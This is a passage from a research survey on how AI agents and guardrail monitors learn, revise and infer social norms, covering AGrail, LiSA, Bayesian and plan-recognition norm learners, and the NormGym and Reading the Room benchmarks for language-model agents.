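Monitors for language-model agents increasingly keep what they learn in text. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, describe one that stores a list of checks for each type of action. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It restates the action in general terms and retrieves the checks stored for similar actions.
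2. A language model, the Analyzer, rewords checks, merges repeated ones and adds any that seem to be missing.
3. A second copy of the model, the Executor, deletes checks that are redundant, mistaken or likely to block legitimate work. It carries out the rest by reasoning or with a tool.
4. The monitor allows or blocks the action and saves the revised list.

For instance, before an agent moves a file, a check might test whether the move would overwrite an existing file.

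Luo and colleagues tested the memory on safety rules for an agent that uses websites. Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 95.6% without a memory, 96.5% with a memory that was frozen after training, and 99.1% when the monitor kept revising it. The figures for GPT-4o-mini under the same conditions were 67.9%, 70.9% and 84.1%. Most of the benefit came from continued revision. The weaker model was also sensitive to the order of the cases, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points across shuffled sequences, compared with 1.2 for Claude. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may leave less room for improvement.

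Luo and colleagues then used the same memory in a task about access to hospital records. Performance didn't drop with Claude and fell by 5.6% with GPT-4o, which suggests that old checks do little harm in a new task. To measure forgetting, one would have to test the system on the websites again, using the memory as it stood after the hospital task.

AGrail's models revise the checks against written safety criteria, without corrections from users. They can find better ways to apply a stated norm, but if users change their minds, someone has to rewrite the criteria. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, instead build the memory from mistakes that users report. A language model turns the reports into general rules, for example that sharing public information is fine even for people in confidential jobs. Each rule has a count s of cases that support it and a count c of cases that contradict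 it. The monitor uses a rule only if its confidence passes a threshold:

confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how reliable the rule might be, given its record, and a low quantile gives a cautious estimate. With δ at 5%, a rule with no contradictions has a confidence of only 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.87 after 20.

When similar cases have conflicting labels, LiSA writes narrower rules for each label. For example, it might split a rule about mentioning that a friend attended a lecture into one for ordinary public talks and one for fringe meetings. LiSA periodically rebuilds its rules from all the reports, because only adding new rules would create overlaps and make the result depend on the order of the reports. Kim and colleagues found that the narrow rules contributed more to performance than any other part of the system, and that the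 system remained robust when 20% of the reported labels were wrong.

This design handles new settings better than changed views. Five contradictions would lower the confidence of the rule with 20 supporting cases from 0.87 to about 0.64, which might still pass a lenient threshold. The old reports also stay in the collection, so if users now reject what they used to accept, LiSA may treat the conflict as a boundary between two contexts and write a rule for each, even though one of the rules is obsolete.

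Two other systems store their knowledge as executable code instead of sentences. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) builds up a collection of independently audited checking tools and reports an average F1 gain of 22% over existing defences. *VEPA* (2026) searches for policy updates that repair reported failures while causing as few regressions as possible, where a regression is a case that the old policy got right and the new one gets wrong. This protects old settings well, but when views on what counts as a violation change, some old verdicts are no longer right. Somebody would have to remove those cases first, or the search would count correct changes as regressions.

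## How can an agent infer norms by watching others?

Most of the systems described so far learn from labels, corrections or written criteria. A newcomer to a community may have none of these and can only watch the other members. Suppose a delivery robot starts work in an office building where people expect robots to keep away from the east door, but this isn't written down anywhere. The robot might see the receptionist rebuke another robot for using the east door. It might also notice that other robots keep using the west door even when the east door would be quicker.

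Sanctions and detours tend to appear in different communities. Agents take detours only when they comply with a norm, whereas a sanction requires somebody to break it and somebody else to object. Sanctions therefore teach a newcomer little when nearly everyone complies.

### Learning from sanctions

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, simulated a restaurant in which an agent works out that customers are expected to tip. The agent doesn't know the norm, but it can recognise a sanction, just as a person can tell from shouting and gestures that someone is displeased without hearing the words. It then learns which situations lead to sanctions. Because the violation is a failure to tip, the agent has to notice that an action did not happen.

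A sanction often doesn't reveal which norm somebody broke. According to *Reading the Room* (2026), which studies language models, people commonly sanction one another through silence, avoidance or withdrawal of cooperation. It reports that arbitrary rules with such vague sanctions are especially hard to learn from observation alone. If a muddy robot comes through the east door at noon and the receptionist frowns, the problem could be the mud, the door or the hour. An agent watching this would need to see how the receptionist reacts to clean robots, other doors and other times to tell which.

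### Learning from detours

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe a method, first presented at a workshop in 2013, that needs no sanctions. It assumes that the observer knows every plan the others could use to reach their goals, such as all the routes through the building, but not the norms. Each candidate norm makes a step or a state obligatory or prohibited within some larger task. The observer works as follows:

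1. List every possible obligation, and start with no prohibitions.
2. Watch one delivery and work out which plan the robot is following, much as a parser works out the structure of a sentence from its words.
3. Mark every step of that plan as possibly obligatory and definitely not prohibited.
4. Generate all other plans with the same starting point and the same goal. Mark the steps that occur only in those plans as possibly prohibited.
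5. Keep only the obligations that every such delivery has met, and drop any prohibition that a delivery has broken.
6. Repeat with the next delivery.

Suppose every delivery to the second floor goes through either the west or the east door and then up the lift. After one delivery through the west door, the observer's list contains possible obligations to use the west door and the lift, and a possible prohibition on the east door. Twenty more deliveries by the same route leave the list unchanged, so using the lift remains a possible obligation even though there is no other way up. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge this kind of false positive and propose filtering out obligations that agents meet only because they have no alternative.

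The method also ignores how much effort each route takes. It treats an unused shortcut and an unused long way round as equally good evidence of a prohibition, although agents would usually avoid the long way round even if it were allowed. Oren and Meneguzzi leave differences in effort to future work.

In this basic version, the observer permanently drops the prohibition if even one robot uses the east door. To cope with occasional violators, Oren and Meneguzzi give each candidate norm two counts, one for the observations that fit it and one for those that don't. The observer keeps a candidate if the ratio of the first count to the second exceeds a threshold. If 19 robots use the west door and one uses the east door, the ratio for the prohibition is 19, which would pass a threshold of 5, for example. If the observer infers that the same step is both obligatory and prohibited, it discards both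 norms.

The published listing has a mistake that makes this extension fail. It never adds to the count against an obligation, so any step that an agent has taken even once is treated as obligatory. After the single trip through the east door, using that door would count as obligatory, the final check would find that this contradicts the prohibition, and the observer would discard both norms. Presumably, every delivery that skips a step should count against an obligation to take it. The obligation to use the east door would then have one delivery for it and 19 against, and the observer would keep the prohibition.

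There is little evidence that the method works. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished test on a simulated road network, in which a simpler version of the method found the norms when every driver complied. With few observed journeys, it also found many obligations that didn't exist.

### Weighing both kinds of evidence

A Bayesian learner can combine detours, violations and sanctions in one calculation. The prior is its belief in a rule before it sees any evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed conduct if the rule is in force, and the posterior is the updated belief. The update is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the rule is in force divided by the probability that it isn't:

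new odds = old odds × p(conduct | norm) / p(conduct | no norm)

In an example with invented numbers, the newcomer initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to the existence of the norm "do not use the east door". Half of all robots would use that door if there were no norm, compared with 5% if there were one. A robot that uses the door has a 0.8 probability of being rebuked if the norm exists and a 0.01 probability if it doesn't.

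| What the newcomer sees | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.10 |
| Five robots use the west door | (0.95/0.5)⁵ = 24.8 | 0.73 |
| A sixth uses the east door and gets a rebuke | (0.05/0.5) × (0.8/0.01) = 8 | 0.96 |
| Or: the sixth uses the east door and gets no rebuke | (0.05/0.5) × (0.2/0.99) = 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last two rows are alternatives, and both start from 0.73. The sixth robot's choice of door would by itself lower the belief to 0.22, but the rebuke raises it above 0.73. So a violation can strengthen the newcomer's belief in a norm if the newcomer also sees the response.

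The missing rebuke lowers the newcomer's belief so much only because the newcomer expects 80% of violations to draw one. If it expected 10%, the belief would fall to 0.20 instead of 0.05, hardly lower than if the newcomer couldn't see rebukes at all. A learner that overestimates how strictly a community enforces its norms will therefore overlook the loosely enforced ones.

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) developed this kind of learner in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. They assume that a fixed share of agents choose at random among the plans that comply with the norm, while the rest choose at random among all plans. If there are two doors and 90% of robots are in the compliant group, the other 10% split evenly between the doors, so 5% of all robots use the east door, as in the example. They also allow for unnoticed violations and for punishments unrelated to a norm.

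The learner uses odds because candidate norms can overlap. In a building with only two doors, "don't use the east door" and "use the west door" require the same conduct. The probabilities of the candidate norms therefore needn't add up to 1, but the learner can still compare each norm with the hypothesis that there is no norm.

In their experiments, simulated agents travelled through a network of 35 points under seven norms, and the learner chose from 1,932 candidate norms. To be cautious, it obeyed the 18 or so highest-ranked candidates, including any that were less likely than there being no norm at all. Precision is the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant plans that the learner was willing to use. The table compares the learner with a method that learns from sanctions alone and with Oren and Meneguzzi's method, each after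 20 observations.

| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian: precision / recall | Sanctions only: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian learner clearly did best, but about a third of its plans still broke a norm. The conditions also suited it, because the simulated agents chose their plans in exactly the way it assumed, and they noticed and punished about 98% of violations. Those punishments allowed it to learn the norms even when every agent ignored them.

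Cranefield and colleagues attribute the zeros to the other methods inferring many more norms and so ruling out nearly everything. That fits plan recognition, which inferred 25 to 27 norms. The sanctions-only method inferred 8 to 17, fewer than the Bayesian learner obeyed, so its problem must have been which norms it inferred. Plan recognition also used a threshold of 0.5, which keeps a candidate norm when just over a third of its counts are favourable. A stricter threshold might have worked better.

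### Where the candidate rules come from

A learner that chooses from a fixed list of candidate norms can't learn one that its designers left out. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate rules of any length. The grammar also sets the prior probabilities. "No norm" starts at 0.5, and each extra condition makes a rule less likely, so a rule about blocks of any colour starts out more probable than one about green blocks. The learner can't check every rule, so it repeatedly changes a random part of its current rule and tends to keep changes that raise the rule's posterior probability.

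The experiment used a simulated robot arm that sorts coloured blocks into three zones. The norm was that after putting a red block in zone 1, the arm had to put the next block in zone 2, although it could always put square blocks in zone 3. The learner ranked this norm or an equivalent one highest as long as no more than about 25% of the task runs ignored it. Above that level, it sometimes ranked "no norm" higher. The experiment tested only this one norm, with three trials at each level of non-compliance. The learner was also given the level in advance, which a newcomer to a real community would have to estimate.

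### Picking apples and cleaning a river

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan test a Bayesian learner in a Markov game, where several agents act at each step and the next state depends only on the current state and their actions. The agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Apples grow more slowly when the river is polluted, which happens unless somebody cleans it. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian", so norms can depend on role.

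The learner watches three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. It considers 68 candidate rules (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) and starts with a belief of 0.05 in each. The experienced agents follow five of these rules. Two prohibit taking apples from another agent's territory and taking them where few are left. The other three are obligations, including that cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted and that farmers must pay cleaners. Nobody sanctions anyone, so the learner must infer the rules from the agents' behavior alone.

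Unlike plan recognition, this method takes the cost of a detour into account. The learner calculates how valuable each action would be to an agent that followed a given rule, and assumes that

p(action | rule) ∝ exp(value of the action under that rule)

An apple is worth 1 point, and an agent loses 1 point for breaking a prohibition. Suppose an agent can only pick an apple or leave it, and nothing else matters. Without a rule against picking, it would leave the apple 27% of the time. With the rule, the apple and the penalty cancel out, so it would leave the apple 50% of the time. Each apple an agent leaves therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 1.9, and leaving something worth less would multiply them by less. Seeing ten apples left in a row would raise the learner's belief in the rule from 0.05 to above 0.95, the level at which it starts to obey a rule.

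The learner picked up most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while methods that learn only by trial and error can need millions. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. The learner's average belief in that norm was only about 0.4 at the end. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map to pay, and often failed. The learner frequently took these failures as a sign that no such norm existed.

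This can happen in an example with invented numbers. Suppose farmers would pay in time in 20% of cases without a norm, and the learner expects 95% with one. Each payment multiplies the odds of the norm by 4.75, and each failure multiplies them by 0.06. If farmers who are trying to pay succeed half the time, the failures outweigh the payments and the learner's belief in the norm falls, even though farmers pay far more often than they would without one. A learner that accounted for the task's difficulty would expect 50%. A payment would then multiply the odds by 2.5 and a failure by 0.63, so the belief would rise. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan likewise conclude that a better learner should distinguish failed attempts from the absence of a norm.

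The learner also adopted many rules that nobody was following. With all five norms in force, it found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. That works out at about 13 accepted rules, about nine of them false. It also accepted about nine false rules with only one norm in force, which suggests that most of them came from the environment rather than from misreading the norms. For example, regular cleaning kept the river's pollution from ever exceeding 55%, so the learner concluded that agents mustn't move when pollution is above that level.

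Other false rules were near-copies of real ones, such as cleaning the river at 40% pollution as well as at 30%. The learner updates its belief in each rule separately, so strong evidence for one rule doesn't lower its belief in a similar rule that explains the same conduct. Near-copies do little harm to an agent that is only trying to avoid sanctions, but a system that sanctions others would punish agents for breaking rules that the group doesn't have.

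### When members are replaced

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents, two in each role, limited lifespans. Three of the agents knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer in the same role replaced it and began with a belief of 0.05 in every rule.

The prohibition on picking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Every agent obeyed it, so a newcomer had five others to learn from. The obligations died out, and they didn't reliably persist even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner could learn its duties only from the other cleaner, and only when the river was dirty enough.

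The way agents handled uncertainty made this worse. Every ten steps, each agent randomly chose which rules to follow, favoring more credible ones. An agent on its way to the river could therefore abandon the job, which left the others with even less evidence that the obligation existed. If agents had committed to finishing tasks they started, the obligations might have lasted longer.

Unlike these agents, members of a real group can also explain norms to newcomers. But the experiment suggests that in a group with high turnover, the norms most at risk are duties that belong to a few people and rarely come up. At the help desk, a norm that the coordinator thanks departing volunteers could vanish after two changes of coordinator without anyone deciding to drop it.

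Norms could also appear without anyone having decided on them. When three learners started with no experienced agent to copy, each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took this behavior as evidence that the rules were real. They converged on shared rules, many of them arbitrary, such as not moving while facing east. Li and colleagues cite research in which such rules help groups coordinate and enforce norms, so they aren't necessarily useless. But when a learner watches other learners, the behavior it takes as evidence of a norm may have come from its own earlier guesses.

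### Learning the limits before the task

An agent that learns a task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, can break many norms before it learns to avoid them. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, have their agent learn from demonstrations what it may do before it practises the task. If the demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats those as permitted and all others as forbidden. It then uses reinforcement learning only in states where more than one action is permitted.

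They tested this in a simulated supermarket with 12 norms, including bans on shoplifting, bumping into shelves and leaving a cart unattended. The first task was to walk to the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent found an obligatory action for 278 (80%) of the 349 positions where it had to decide what to do. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. On the full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations per attempt early in training.

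The speed comparison leaves out the training behind the demonstrations, which came from an agent that had itself trained for 2,500 attempts with a penalty for every violation. Most of the 278 "obligations" are probably just that agent's usual route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action may look obligatory only because it is the best one available. Treating habits as obligations is safe for an agent avoiding violations, but a monitor that did the same would punish shoppers for taking a different aisle.

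The agent can also look for broader norms by comparing complete shopping trips. It finds places that the trips have in common and checks what changed between them. From two trips with different shopping lists, it concluded that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These rules don't mention specific positions, so they could apply in a supermarket with a different layout. But two trips are very little evidence, and a customer who finds nothing to buy would break the rule about putting something in the basket.

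Scheutz and Little's guarantee against violations holds only if demonstrators always comply and actions always have the expected result. If the agent slid across a slippery floor to a spot that no demonstrator had visited, it would have no permitted action.

### Following a norm that changes

Some of these methods can learn that a norm has become more lenient, but not that it has become stricter. Once a demonstrator takes a new action, Scheutz and Little's agent permits it, and no later demonstration can make it forbidden again. The basic version of plan recognition has the same limitation. If the building bans the east door after robots have used it, the observer will never learn of the ban. FeDAL probably has the opposite weakness and can't learn that a norm has become more lenient.

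A Bayesian learner can lower its belief in a norm as well as raise it, but the more evidence it already has, the more slowly its belief changes. Suppose 100 robots in a row use the west door, and the building then drops the norm. Half of the robots now use the east door, and nobody objects. With the same invented numbers as before, the newcomer has to watch about 38 more robots before its belief falls to 0.5.

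Discounting old evidence speeds this up. Let E be the accumulated evidence for the norm, which the learner adds to the logarithm of its prior odds. Before each new observation x, it multiplies E by a factor d below 1:

E_new = d · E_old + log [p(x | norm) / p(x | no norm)]

With d at 0.95, the belief falls to about 0.15 after only six robots, if they alternate between the doors. A lower d makes the learner react faster but also makes it overreact to single observations. At 0.9, one unpunished trip through the east door would lower a belief of 0.99 to 0.42, although the norm might still be in force.

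The learner should apply the discount only when it sees conduct that bears on the norm. If it discounted by 5% every day, it would lose more than 95% of its evidence about fire drills after two months without one. But a norm may change during those two months, so the learner should perhaps become a little less sure of it even without new evidence.

The newcomer also needs to recognise when something other than the norm has changed. If the receptionist goes on leave, rebukes stop, and every unpunished trip through the east door counts as evidence against a norm that people still hold. Tracking how often violations of other norms are rebuked would help, because a drop across all of them suggests weaker enforcement. If builders block the east door, every robot will use the west door, and the newcomer may infer that the east door is banned. Oren and Meneguzzi's method is open to this mistake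 because it assumes that the available plans never change.

Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to keep up with changing norms, but there is little evidence about how well they work. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists incremental updates, Bayesian updating and reasoning from past cases as ways to follow a drifting norm without relearning everything. Savarimuthu and colleagues report that their restaurant agent can add, remove and modify norms, and can adjust its own settings based on whether it succeeds in identifying a norm. Cranefield and Dhiman leave incremental learning to future work, and Cranefield and colleagues kept the norms fixed throughout each experiment. A direct test would reverse one norm halfway through an experiment and count how many observations the learner needs to detect the change, and how often it reports a change when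 there was none.

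## Can language-model agents learn an unfamiliar local norm?

A Bayesian learner can only find rules that its designers' list or grammar allows, whereas a language model can write its own hypothesis about a norm in plain words. A language model can also read and apply a norm that somebody else has written, which is easier than forming its own hypothesis.

### Judging events against a stated norm

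*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this. The researchers generated 80 stories about a family of four. Each story was a list of 6 to 30 events, such as somebody entering the study or moving a tomato, with a ringing phone or a meowing cat as irrelevant detail. The researchers gave three models each story with ten household norms and asked which norms the family had violated. Five norms were prohibitions, such as not entering an occupied bathroom, and five were obligations, such as keeping vegetables in the refrigerator.

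Three people also judged each story, and the majority's answer counted as correct. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that the majority saw and raised a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. Its accuracy and error rates imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%, slightly below Mixtral and far above Llama 2.

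ChatGPT-4 scored 90% on prohibitions and 82.5% on obligations. He et al. suggest that prohibitions may be more common in the models' training text. But the whole gap comes from two obligations, the refrigerator norm (62.5%) and a norm requiring the person closest to a ringing phone to answer it (70%). ChatGPT-4 averaged 92.5% on the other three. The models had no floor plan of the house, so they may have been unable to tell who was closest to the phone.

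ChatGPT-4 also seemed better at norms for particular family roles (94%) than at norms for everyone (81%). However, these averages match the published results for individual norms only if two norms, one of each kind, are counted in each other's category. With both in their own categories, the averages are closer, at 89% and 85%.

Later results are better, at least for large models. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a record of a software agent's actions on a website violated a written policy. Some violations emerge only over several steps, as when an agent allowed to buy one cake adds a second to the basket. About 42% of the 60,000 policy-record pairs were violations, so always answering "no violation" would score 58%. The largest open models from the Qwen and Llama families scored above 88%, while models with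 3 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61% and 69%. People who relabelled 287 of the pairs agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time, so the best models may be about as accurate as the labels allow.

Each policy in this benchmark was deliberately precise and had one checkable constraint. More complicated norms are still harder. In Chowdhury and colleagues' stories, models did worst when a bystander punished other people for failing to punish a violator. Their median accuracy was 75% on those stories and about 96% on stories about ordinary violations. Pictures also made the task harder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.75% on written stories to 92.5% on comic strips.

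Even a model that understands a norm perfectly can't apply it without the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases in which the agent can't see the fact that determines whether an action is a violation, such as something that happened earlier in the session. A separate checker with access to those facts reached 93.0% accuracy. The phone norm is a similar case, since a floor plan might have helped more than a better model would have.

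The model that judges reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments has instructions to ignore unstated norms. An agent new to a setting can't ignore them, because they may be the norms it needs to learn.

### How NormGym hides a norm

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether agents can learn a norm they couldn't have known in advance. Each community is set on a grid of cells that represents a place, such as a café, a library or a post office. Between six and ten agents move around the grid, divided into three groups by shirt colour. The model under test controls a newcomer, which has to complete two goals in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Simple planning programs control the other agents. At each step, an agent can move one cell or wait.

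Formally, this is a Markov decision process in which the newcomer can see the state s of the community but not its norm n\*. For any norm n, the function w determines whether agent j's latest move was permissible:

w_n^j(s, a, s′) = 1 if norm n permits the move, and 0 if it doesn't

Here a stands for the actions of all the agents and s′ for the state that follows. The sanction on agent j and the newcomer's reward are

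ω^j = 1 − w_{n\*}^j(s, a, s′)

reward = task reward − λ · ω^newcomer

A sanction marks the agent with a red X that everyone can see for one step. Each goal earns 10 points and the penalty λ is 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals. The forbidden move still works, so the newcomer can't discover the norm by testing which moves are possible.

One of the 50 norms prohibits leaving through the bottom door. If x′ is the cell that an agent moves to and d_B is that door, a move is permissible when x′ ≠ d_B. This is much like the ban on the east door in the office building, except that here there is no reason for it. Li and colleagues made all the norms arbitrary so that common sense wouldn't reveal them. The norms belong to four families:

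| Family | Norms | What makes a move permissible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where the agent goes | Don't leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when it moves | Never move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | Where it stands relative to others | Queue in a line that bends left |
| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a shared resource | Orange shirts leave through the left door, green through the bottom door and blue through the right |

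The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses an action and writes down what it believes the norm is and how confident it is. At least one other agent ignores the norm during this phase, so the newcomer can observe violations.

The newcomer then takes its final belief into six tests and can't revise it. Three tests are in the café, with new goals and starting positions, and three are in a place it hasn't seen. In every test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. For the bottom-door norm, the newcomer has to sit near that door before it leaves. The main measure is joint success:

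Joint = 1 if the newcomer completes both goals and Σ_t ω_t = 0, and otherwise 0

where the sum counts the newcomer's sanctions during the test. Counting violations alone would reward an agent that never moves. Li and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained conventional reinforcement learners separately on each norm, for a million steps each. Without penalties, these learners completed nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and the better of the two designs had a joint success rate of only 12.7%.

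### How well the models did

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in unseen places | Goals completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models did much worse, with joint success between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

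In the two GPT-5.6 Sol rows, telling the model the norm more than doubled its joint success, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. What the models learned mostly carried over to other places. For example, Claude Opus 5 passed 83 of 150 tests in the café and 77 of 150 elsewhere.

The human figure of 88.0% counts only the best result on each norm, so it doesn't show that people are better than the models. Fifty people tried two norms each, an average of four attempts per norm, and the figure corresponds to success on 22 of the 25 norms. If attempts were independent and each either succeeded or failed outright, people who succeeded 41% of the time would produce about the same figure with four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues included this baseline to check that the norms were learnable, and it shows that most of them were.

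The ranking of the top two models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5's lead in the café comes entirely from the queueing norms, where it passed 66.7% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 20.8%. On the other three families of norms combined, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, at 55% against 50%. Each model learned each norm only once, and all six tests of that norm depended on the resulting belief, so one lucky or unlucky run in the café could change several results at once.

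### Why the agents stop learning

To find out where learning fails, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every belief from 1 to 7 for how closely it matched the true norm. People agreed with about 70% of a sample of these ratings. Among the stronger models, beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then stalled, usually before they were fully correct, even though the agents kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

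Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at learning from other members of a community. That would be a serious weakness, because sanctions are partly meant for onlookers. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions influence behaviour largely by showing everyone else what is normative.

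Even an ideal learner would show some of this pattern. A single compliant act is usually weaker evidence than a violation followed by a rebuke, as the Bayesian calculations for the east door illustrated. Also, when the newcomer breaks the norm, its belief about the norm is usually wrong, so its own violations are especially likely to expose a mistake. If it sees another agent sanctioned at the bottom door but already knows that door is off limits, it has no mistake to correct.

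The memory that Li and colleagues gave the agents may also have contributed. It held the last ten steps and up to five older steps with sanctions. The detailed description of the memory lists sanctions on the newcomer but not on others, although the main text describes the record more broadly. If the detailed description is complete, another agent's red X was visible for one step and was not recorded in the memory.

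GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. That is about three per step, so the model could have noticed the contradiction at almost any point, even with no memory. It gave up the belief only when it was sanctioned itself.

### Beliefs with extra rules

An agent can pass the tests without an accurate belief about the norm. Li and colleagues broke the final beliefs into separate rules and found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were spurious, meaning the community had no such norm. Another 29% only repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, the model correctly described how to join the queue and move forward, but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct.

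As in the apple-picking simulation, extra rules do more harm when an agent sanctions others than when it only has to comply. Joint success is therefore a better measure of whether an agent can fit into a community than of whether it could enforce that community's norms.

An agent could learn extra rules by copying habits that nobody enforces. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test for six of the norms but did worse on the two that prohibited using a door. Li and colleagues write in the main text that the model never mistook the habit for the norm, but their appendix describes a run in which it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on the door.

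*Reading the Room*, which shares two authors with NormGym, found much more copying. A small model joins two others that are discussing exam questions, and they share their reasoning with it only if it follows a hidden norm. The experiments use 48 norms, such as including a musical-note symbol or replacing "and" with an invented word. If the small model violates the norm, it receives only the reply "No response."

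A memory of past discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn these norms, even with a frontier model. Results improved when the researchers added a module that looks for a norm and edits the newcomer's messages to follow it. Some of the improvement may come from making the model aware that there is a norm to find. The most successful module, which imitates examples from other members without first describing the rule, followed the norm about 61% of the time. Averaged across modules, the rate ranged from about 35% when the module used GPT-5 Nano to 69% when it used Gemma 4 31B.

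The type of norm also mattered. Agents followed norms about inserting a symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, only 17% of the time. In some of these failures, the agents may have learned the norm but miscounted.

The researchers then gave individual members habits of their own, which the group didn't enforce. Newcomers that were better at following the norm also copied more of these habits. In one run, the norm was to include a single symbol, but the model concluded that every message needed that symbol, another symbol and two particular words. Comparing members could have ruled out some of these requirements, since a habit that only one member has can't be necessary for taking part.

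Making the habits take up more of each message didn't help. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy on the exam questions and norm-following fell by more than half. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

These results don't necessarily conflict with NormGym's. GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger than most of the models in *Reading the Room*, a red X is a clearer signal than silence, and Li and colleagues used only norms that the model had already learned perfectly. Copying may therefore be a bigger problem where sanctions are vague, as they often are among people.

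### Can training teach the skill?

Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained it separately for each family of norms, so every test used a new norm from a family the model had trained on. They compared four training tasks: picking the norm from a list after reading a record of events, choosing a permissible action, judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm, and a combination of acting and judging.

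For each question, the model gives four answers, and each answer i earns a reward r_i that depends mainly on whether it is correct. Training then makes an answer more likely if it did better than the other three on average:

A_i = r_i − (1/3) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success in NormGym |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
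| Choosing an action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Acting and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

All of these figures are for held-out norms. The model learned every training task fairly well, but little of that carried over to learning a norm through interaction. The best result, 13.7%, is seven successes in 51 tests. The model trained only on judging others detected violations reasonably well but never passed a test as a newcomer. So a model that can judge other agents' conduct from a record of past sanctions can't necessarily learn and follow the norm itself.

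The gain from 0.0% to 13.7% may not come only from the combined task. Unlike the untrained model, every trained model except the one trained only on judging first learned from successful runs by other language models. The share of goals completed also rose from 23.5% to 44.1%, so part of the gain could reflect better navigation. After training, the model's beliefs still barely changed in response to what other agents did.

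### When the norm changes midway

NormGym makes learning easier than it would be in most real communities. Its sanctions are immediate, public and always correct, whereas a receptionist's frown an hour after a violation would be much harder to interpret. The other members also follow scripts, and each community has a single norm.

The norm also stays fixed throughout each run in both NormGym and *Reading the Room*. Li and colleagues mention changing norms as a topic for future work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a committed minority of language-model agents overturned an established convention. This is some evidence that a group's conventions can change, but it doesn't show how soon a newcomer or a normative system would notice.

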